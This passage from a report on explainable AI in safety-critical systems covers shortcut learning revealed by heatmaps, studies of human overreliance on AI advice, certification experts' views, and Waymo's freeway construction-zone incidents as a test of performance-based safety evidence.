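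*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that a classifier that had won a PASCAL VOC competition also recognised trains by their rails and boats by the water around them. Testing on photographs from elsewhere would probably have exposed its reliance on the source tag, because accuracy on horses would have dropped. It might well have missed the reliance on rails, since trains nearly always stand on rails. To find that fault, someone would have had to think of testing photographs of empty tracks. The Lamarr Institute's *Why AI needs to be explainable* describes a similar hypothetical fault in a driving system that recognises pedestrians by the pavement and so misses one on a cycle path of a different colour.

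Examining heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that shrinks them to a standard size, groups those with similar patterns and picks out groups that differ sharply from the rest. This analysis revealed a fault in the neural network too, which partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that the developers' software had added to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object by hand and missed the fault.

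Changing how the software padded the pictures altered the network's output considerably. Testing on new photographs would probably not have exposed the fault, because the same software would have padded them the same way. This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can lead developers to a fault that nobody suspects and ordinary testing would miss.

### X-ray models that recognised the source

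DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of model that researchers were then proposing for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. As in the earlier studies, the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The 408 positive ones came from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a single US hospital. A model could therefore do well just by recognising where an X-ray came from.

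The first warning came from testing the models on X-rays from a different place, Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers then used two forms of explanation to find out why. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image edges, arrows and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers also trained networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed the side markers as well.

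The researchers checked this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, and its odds for the positive patient fell by a factor of about 280. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease.

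DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainability should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. For example, the patient's position in the picture differed between positive and negative X-rays in both the US and Spanish data, so an outside test would overstate the performance of a model that used this difference. This is a good argument against relying on outside tests alone, but in this case the outside test revealed a problem and the explanations helped to locate its cause.

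### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in image classifiers. In one test, they placed every bird in the training pictures against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time even with no animal in the picture. Most of the 15 feature-based explanation methods they tried correctly highlighted the background.

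The methods were much worse at exposing wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared heatmaps for the same picture from a model trained with the right label and one trained with the wrong label. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so a developer could not have spotted the wrong labels from the heatmaps. Some methods also failed a version of the randomisation test for saliency maps.

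The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the model's answers and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend selling the model. Median ratings under the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

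They more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. Checking the answers this way would not expose a typical shortcut, because a model that relies on one gives the right answers until it is in real use.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

A developer who suspects a shortcut can test for it directly, but shortcuts nobody has thought of are more dangerous. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, which got the tag. To test a model, they added the mark to pictures the model had put in other classes. They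 counted the model as faulty if its answer changed to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

On tagged images, the faulty hand X-ray model's heatmaps were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with similarity scores from 0.65 to 0.81, so someone who already suspected the tag could have confirmed their suspicion. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

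A heatmap of an X-ray without the tag cannot highlight the tag, just as the engine alarm's attributions of 4, 3 and 0 cannot show that oil pressure matters. Heatmaps of untagged hand X-rays did differ between the faulty and sound models, with similarity below 0.4 for three of the four methods. But a developer who has only one model cannot make this comparison.

The heatmaps also gave false alarms. Heatmaps from the sound hand X-ray model, which ignored the tag, still had similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 with the map that highlighted only the tag. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations depend more on how noticeable a feature is than on how useful it is for the task.

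Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table shows the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale. The concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses to test, such as stripes.

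| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw an explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none. The difference was statistically significant, so the explanations made people more doubtful, but a 3 does not mean they rejected the model. Those who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound model a 3. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model.

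Nobody had suspected the source tag, but a fifth of the horse pictures had it, so anyone who examined enough heatmaps would have come across it. Its discovery therefore only seems to conflict with these results. Finding a rarer mark would take much more work or luck.

### What recent studies add

Newer methods are meant to reduce this dependence on luck. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heatmaps from many pictures into a summary. These summaries exposed planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the pictures contained them. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) describes tools that let developers repeat the source-tag analysis across a whole dataset.

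Summaries don't help much if people cannot see the shortcut in the picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work on models that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The researchers compared the models' heatmaps with those of models that predicted sex or race, and found that the diagnoses relied partly on these characteristics. Nobody has to recognise the pattern by eye for this comparison to work, but someone has to think of checking for sex or race.

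*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that most methods for removing shortcuts assume someone has already identified them. It proposes searching a network's internal activity for suspicious patterns without using shortcut labels, then suppressing those patterns to see whether the model improves. *RoentMod* (2025) instead edits X-rays to test what a model responds to, partly because experts would otherwise have to review large sets of heatmaps by hand.

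Recent studies suggest that the design of an explanation affects whether people notice a fault. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), non-experts examined biased models using five kinds of display, including SHAP and LIME. The better they understood the display, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants used explanations with different amounts of persuasive padding to review eight bar exam candidates. The padding increased support for a discriminatory model. A developer who wants reviewers to find faults should therefore first test the display on a model with a known fault.

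### What certification experts think

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainability and certification between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). All lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own contacts, so the group may not be representative.

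The experts had used explanations successfully to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data better. They expected explanations to be less useful in certification. Three predicted a low impact, three between low and medium, eight medium, and one between medium and high.

They gave several reasons. Almost all thought that nobody can properly measure explainability, at least without user studies, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. Some methods give different results each time, and different methods can disagree about the same output. Some experts doubted that any method could be comprehensive enough for a complex system. Two reported poor results with time series, and one said that the methods he or she tested could not detect patterns in a signal's frequencies. That is discouraging for engine monitoring, because a worn bearing often shows up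 in the frequencies at which an engine vibrates.

The planted-fault experiments help explain why developers and certifiers might value the same methods differently. A developer who sees a heatmap highlight a source tag can remove the tag and check whether the answer changes, but a certifier who sees nothing suspicious in the heatmaps cannot conclude that there is no shortcut. Yet Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing interpretability to show that a model relies on relevant data and not on artefacts.

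Two experts raised a problem with the certification process. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation may be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest, and a dishonest manufacturer can manipulate some kinds of explanation to hide a fault. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, or certifiers would need enough expertise to check how manufacturers produced them. Fresz and colleagues think such a guarantee is hardly possible with current methods.

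## Do explanations help operators catch the system's mistakes?

Most experiments have not shown that explanations help people recognize when a system is wrong. Many safety cases nevertheless rely on an operator to overrule the system's mistakes, and explanations are meant to help them do so. Explanations often make people follow advice more, whether or not it is right. Clinicians who saw explanations of a deliberately biased model did little better than those who saw only its advice. The exceptions are mostly cases where an explanation made the answer easy to check.

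### Right and wrong advice

Operators rely on a system appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

Suppose pilots respond to 100 outputs of an engine alarm, 90 of them correct. The table gives invented results with and without explanations.

| Advice | Pilot follows it | Pilot rejects it |
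|---|---|---|
| Right (90 cases) | Appropriate: 72 without, 81 with | Underreliance: 18 without, 9 with |
| Wrong (10 cases) | Overreliance: 4 without, 7 with | Appropriate: 6 without, 3 with |

With explanations, the pilots make 84 right decisions instead of 78, but they also follow wrong advice seven times instead of four. Average accuracy alone would make the explanations look like a success and would not show the three extra mistakes. If those mistakes happen when the system gives no alarm for a failing engine, they could outweigh all the gains elsewhere.

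When there are only two possible answers, the average is:

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

If 90% of a system's advice is right, a one-point rise in the share of right advice that people follow offsets a nine-point fall in the share of wrong advice that they reject, leaving average accuracy unchanged. If 99% of the advice is right, the same rise offsets a 99-point fall. Overreliance is therefore hardest to detect from average accuracy in the most accurate systems, which certifiers are also most likely to approve.

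Pilots who always obeyed this alarm would be right 90 times instead of 84. Pilots improve on the alarm only if they catch more of its errors than they add by rejecting correct advice. When a person and a system together do better than either would alone, researchers call it complementary performance.

An experiment cannot detect overreliance if all the advice in it is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations helped, but it included only cases with correct advice, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have raised their scores.

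### Clinicians and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice. The participants, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each was supposed to assess two patients alone, then three with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a biased one. Half also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays that showed what the model had relied on.

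Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the advice added or took away.

| Model | Advice only | Advice and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the improvement could be chance or a modest real benefit. Either way, the heatmaps clearly did not recover all the lost points.

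The bias was obvious. One model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray and to stop relying on it. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might examine explanations more carefully when treating a real patient.

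These results also show how an average can hide harm. If a hospital used such a model with heatmaps and the model's advice was biased for 30% of patients, average accuracy would still rise by about 0.4 points (0.7 × 4.4 − 0.3 × 9.1), but those 30% would get worse diagnoses than without the model.

Other studies with doctors have found that explanations add little benefit beyond the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the map was not statistically significant.

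In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. Seeing an AI system's suggestion significantly changed what they prescribed, but adding a feature-based explanation did not increase the suggestion's influence. Whether the explanations affected a doctor's prescriptions was unrelated to how useful that doctor said the explanations were.

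### People and software of equal skill

Many earlier experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the software in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the software 87%. People with the software's help were right about 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the software's answer.

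Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and software did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The software was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the exam. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by always accepting the software's answers.

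On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the software's recommendation and its confidence. When the software also highlighted the words that supported its recommendation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence level on any of the three tasks.

That flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation helped even when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the software's mistakes on books were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less.

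They also tried to improve the explanations by having a researcher write them by hand, but this did not lead to significantly better decisions on the reviews. Another version also gave reasons for the second most likely answer when the software's confidence was low. People then followed doubtful recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. This may be because someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

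### Feature scores and past cases

Past cases can show whether the model was right about similar cases before, which feature scores cannot. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of explanation on 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Each participant either predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 or guessed their professions from short biographies. They first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a model's advice, which was wrong in six of them. Half of the advice came with feature scores from LIME, and the other half came with the two most similar training cases, along with the model's predictions for them and the true answers.

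| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With past cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When people saw past cases, they did better than either they or the model did alone. The largest difference came when someone had guessed a profession correctly and the model then advised a wrong one. People gave the right answer in 15 of 20 such cases when they saw past cases, but in 7 of 17 when they saw feature scores.

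The model's record on the two past cases seems to explain much of the benefit. Across both tasks, people reached the right answer in 20 of the 23 decisions where the advice was wrong and the model had also been wrong about both past cases. When the advice was wrong but the model had been right about both past cases, they reached the right answer in only 9 of 33 decisions. Showing past cases can therefore also falsely reassure people.

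Chen and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because there were so few participants, and other research conflicts with them. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did less than feature scores to help people judge when to rely on a model. The studies used different kinds of examples, though, which may explain the difference.

### A loan experiment with four forms

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) divided 288 people into six groups. One group decided on loan applications without AI help. Another saw a model's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the other four saw these plus one type of explanation: past cases, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. Each person decided eight practice applications with feedback, then eight more.

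No form of explanation significantly raised accuracy in the planned test. Counterfactual explanations came closest (p = 0.015, against a threshold of 0.01), so the paper's conclusion that they increase accuracy is stronger than this result supports.

The researchers also used a six-item questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys thinking hard. They expected high scorers to make better use of explanations, but found no significant difference in accuracy or in how difficult the task seemed to people. This gives little support to the idea that an employer could solve overreliance by choosing operators who like to think.

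The model was wrong about three of the eight loans, and between 72% and 85% of participants' decisions on those loans agreed with it. On average, participants rejected its wrong advice 23% of the time and its correct advice 31% of the time. They made the correct decision on about 52% of the loans, compared with the 62.5% they would have reached by always agreeing with the model.

The model's stated confidence probably caused much of this. People followed confident advice significantly more often, but the researchers had chosen the loans so that confident advice was right only half the time, while hesitant advice was right three times out of four. That choice made the experiment an unusually hard test, and the result shows the danger of displaying a confidence level, as EASA's objectives require, without checking that confident outputs are right more often.

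### What a person adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

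The outcome depended much more on who was better at the task. When people alone did better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI system alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
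| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These results suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. This is a problem for human oversight, because companies usually want to automate tasks that the software does better than people. An operator who is worse than the system on average may still catch its most dangerous errors, but these averages give no evidence of that.

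*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results. The study again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

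That newer result does not show that explanations helped people catch mistakes. It comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have differed in other ways, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Even if explanations caused the gain, people could have improved by following good advice more often.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Chen and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people often associate explainability with trustworthiness. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which even wrong explanations made listeners more likely to agree. But explanations do not always have this effect, since they did not make advice more influential among the intensive care doctors.

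Researchers can test this idea by showing people explanations that make no sense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses with explanations that matched features to the wrong contributions. Nobody told the clinicians about this. The test covered only ten cases, too few to settle the question.

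Checking an explanation also takes much more effort than following advice, and some displays may discourage people from checking. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study complained that coloured highlights in the biographies made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the text.

An operator who studies an explanation carefully may still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. A feature-based explanation describes how the model reached its answer, so to find a mistake the operator needs to know how much each feature should have counted. Chen and colleagues found eight decisions in which people abandoned a correct judgement about someone's income after seeing feature scores. In five of them, the person said they had little sense of what the answer should be and deferred to the model.

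The engine alarm's attributions have this limitation too. They are the same whether the engine is really hot and shaking or both sensors have failed and are stuck at their maximum readings, so a pilot with no separate gauges could not detect the error.

### Making people check

If people overrely on advice because checking it is too much work, making the advice easier to check should reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with tasks that included mazes, where checking a proposed route is much easier than finding one.

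When the task was hard, people who received explanations used them and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI system's prediction. This overreliance rose when the researchers made the explanations harder to understand and fell when they paid people more for the right answer. People were also willing to give up money for an AI system with clearer explanations. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice" rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

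This is the best evidence that explanations can support oversight, but it applies to answers that people can verify. A route planner could show an air traffic controller that two aircraft would pass too close together, and the controller could check their positions. A diagnosis may not be as quick to verify.

Designers can also force people to think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people to change a meal's ingredients to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Making people wait for the advice, or commit to their own answer first, reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations. Chen and colleagues report that people liked these versions less because they took more effort. Cau and Spano add that participants who enjoyed hard thinking generally performed better, so the method may not help all operators equally.

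Making a judgement first does not always stop people from accepting the model's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, everyone first decided each case alone. When participants had been right and the model was wrong, those who saw feature scores kept to the right answer in only 13 of 31 decisions. They often could not remember their first answer, so a display that kept it in view might work better. Deciding first suits a radiologist who has several minutes for each scan much better than a crew with an alarm sounding during take-off.

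Another option is to give the person a separate part of the task instead of asking them to check everything the system does. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis divided the task this way in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In their 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results, but this is also a comparison between studies.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

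A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve or can override a system's outputs. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned how much this arrangement achieves. They suggested that keeping someone accountable overall is more important. They were talking about finance, where a firm can often reverse a bad decision. Accountability alone would not help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment, although it might give a hospital a stronger reason to test its software beforehand.

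The EU AI Act expects the people overseeing a system to be aware of overreliance, but none of these experiments shows that awareness is enough. A certifier could instead ask for trials that measure how often trained operators reject the system's wrong advice, with enough wrong advice to make the measurement reliable.

The share of errors that operators catch can make a large difference to a safety case. If a system makes r dangerous errors per hour and operators catch a share b of them, r(1 − b) remain. Operators who catch 90% of errors cut the dangerous errors that remain by a factor of ten, but at the 23% rate in the loan experiment, more than three-quarters would remain. Trained pilots would probably do much better than people with little experience of loans. But the participants knew they were in an experiment and met an error in three of every eight cases, whereas a pilot might fly for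 years before the alarm is wrong.

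## Can a system be shown to be safe without explanation?

Operators often fail to catch a system's errors, so safety depends heavily on how rarely the system makes them. There are two main ways to establish how rare errors are without explaining an opaque model. One is to measure the system's performance, first in trials and then in use. The other is to use an interpretable model, which doesn't have to be explained afterwards.

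Performance evidence works well when errors are common enough to count and no single error is too harmful. Interpretable models work well when the inputs are few and meaningful, but some of the most critical systems meet neither set of conditions.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never waited to understand how a treatment works before using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps.

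London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who were given beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, although researchers had some reason to expect each to work.

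London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease. But he also wants more than a good test score, and thinks regulators should approve a model only for the specific tasks on which developers have validated it. He wants developers to test the model on several datasets, look for the conditions in which it fails, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards.

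He applies this to the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The model was right about how often these patients died under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could go home, a use nobody had tested. This is a fair reply, but the researchers recognised the difference between the two tasks only because they could read a similar model's rules.

London's argument is also meant for fields where people know little about causes. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. An aircraft engine is more like the bridge. Engineers know why a worn bearing makes an engine shake and overheat, so they can check an alarm against that knowledge and would need a good reason not to.

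### Reliable processes and double standards

In a related argument, Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that people can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if it comes from a reliable process. Four things can show that the process is reliable: checks that the software works as intended, tests of how well it performs under changed conditions, its past successes and failures, and the expert knowledge that went into it.

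They also object that anyone who trusts a model because of a post-hoc explanation needs a reason to trust the algorithm that produced the explanation. This objection does not apply to the engine alarm's formula, which anyone can check with school algebra. Their account is most useful for systems that have been in use for years, because a new system has no record of success.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, also in 2021, warned that current explanations give clinicians false reassurance about individual patients. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model found a sign of pneumonia there or an irrelevant feature of the image. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. The later trial in which heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model fits this view.

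Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but cannot describe the brain activity that produced it, and the reasons may not be the real causes. Zerilli and colleagues think it is unfair to demand a more detailed account from a machine.

Driving is an example of this double standard. An examiner licenses a new driver after one short test, without asking how the driver's brain recognises a pedestrian. The test can be short because examiners know a lot about people in general. They can assume that someone who handles a junction well will also understand why a police car is weaving across the lanes ahead, but nobody can safely assume this about a trained model.

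### Waymo's two records

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has the best-known performance record of any AI system in a critical role. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also gives the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

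A strict explanation requirement could lead to more injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 18, while human drivers covering the same miles would have had about 100. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until someone could explain the driving software, many of those roughly 80 additional crashes would have happened.

But Waymo's cars also kept driving into freeway construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled its cars in June to fix the software. By then, the cars had entered such zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had driven past ramp closure signs.

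Waymo later resumed freeway service. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too, but kept driving on city streets. It also issued another recall over closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix as of 28 November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

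The good record and the bad one are compatible. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars hit nothing, so an injury rate would not register those entries at all. Even a fault that did injure people could disappear in the average. Suppose that one mile in 1,000 passes through a construction zone, and that the cars have ten times as many injury crashes there as human drivers. If they have 82% fewer everywhere else, their overall rate is:

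0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.19

Waymo could then still report 81% fewer injury crashes, and road workers would face ten times the usual danger.

### What California asked Waymo to explain

California's deployment rules do not require a company to explain how its driving software reaches decisions. The DMV finalised a stricter version on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), but it had approved Waymo under an older one. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in August, gives 21 November 2025 as the date of the latest approval of its operating conditions.

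Under the older rules, a company had to list the conditions its vehicles could not handle, summarise its tests and describe the cause of each significant collision during testing. It also had to certify that it was satisfied the vehicles were safe.

The California DMV's new rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require at least 50,000 miles of testing on public roads before a first permit for most cars. Even if a car completed the test without a crash, the 3/n rule would show only that it probably crashes less than once every 17,000 miles, which is a little more than many Americans drive in a year.

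California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company to describe its safety case, which must show that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover "artificial intelligence safety", outline how the main parts of the system interact, and explain how the company investigates the root causes of incidents.

The California DMV acknowledges in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. It therefore lets each company choose its own standards and methods, and describe how its evidence supports the safety case without submitting all of that evidence. A company could include explanations of its model but could also rely entirely on test results.

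The rules do more to help investigators. Each car must store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and this data must be preserved for three years. The requirement doesn't cover a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything, though the DMV can still ask the company about the incident.

The DMV also didn't have to know why the cars entered the closures before it restricted the cars. Its rules define an "imminent hazard" as a condition likely to cause severe injury before anyone can finish investigating the risk. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Explaining the fault might help Waymo provide that proof, but the proof is about how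 the cars perform.

This is partly a success for performance evidence, because the DMV acted on a fault that had apparently injured nobody and withdrew only the use that had gone wrong, much as London recommends. But the June recall did not stop the cars from entering closures. The November entries may have had a different cause, and Waymo may have fully understood the earlier fault. Still, a regulator that only counts incidents learns that a repair has failed only after cars have again driven into areas where people are working.

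### What a good record leaves out

A trial tests a system only under the conditions that occur during the trial. Suppose an airline tests the engine alarm for a year in a hot country, where the temperature reading of a failing engine is always close to 1, and the alarm catches every fault, as it might. If the aircraft then moves somewhere so cold that a failing engine reads only 0.2, the score can never exceed 4.8, so the alarm will never sound. An engineer could see this immediately from the formula, but not from the trial results.

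Freeways may have been a similar case for Waymo. It offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Street miles are weaker evidence of how safely it drives on freeways, and weaker still for freeways at night with half the lanes closed.

The system can also change after the trial. Lithium is the same drug this year as last year, but developers keep updating driving software. California makes companies apply again before they use a new type of road, expand to a new area or raise a vehicle's top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. That list does not include new versions of the driving software. Waymo's 270 million miles presumably combine many versions, some of which are no longer in use.

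Continued monitoring is the obvious remedy. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask how a company will detect declining performance, drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations of individual outputs could also help. If they showed that an engine alarm had begun to depend mostly on temperature instead of vibration, engineers could investigate before it missed a fault. This assumes that the explanations are faithful, which is hard to establish for large networks.

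Even a huge record cannot establish how often very rare failures happen. In the US, road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be typical over 270 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car over that distance, the record would barely be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars were less deadly than average. No feasible trial is long enough to show that a failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours.

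Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to London differently, arguing that a model helps patients only if clinicians use it well. Clinicians may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate system that they can interpret, and insisting on the more accurate one could then be the lethal prejudice. London's own standard partly answers this, because a trial that measures patients' outcomes should show the effects of clinicians ignoring or misusing an opaque model. The reply is much stronger against accuracy figures from tests of the model alone, which include many of those that developers publish.

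### Rudin's case for readable models

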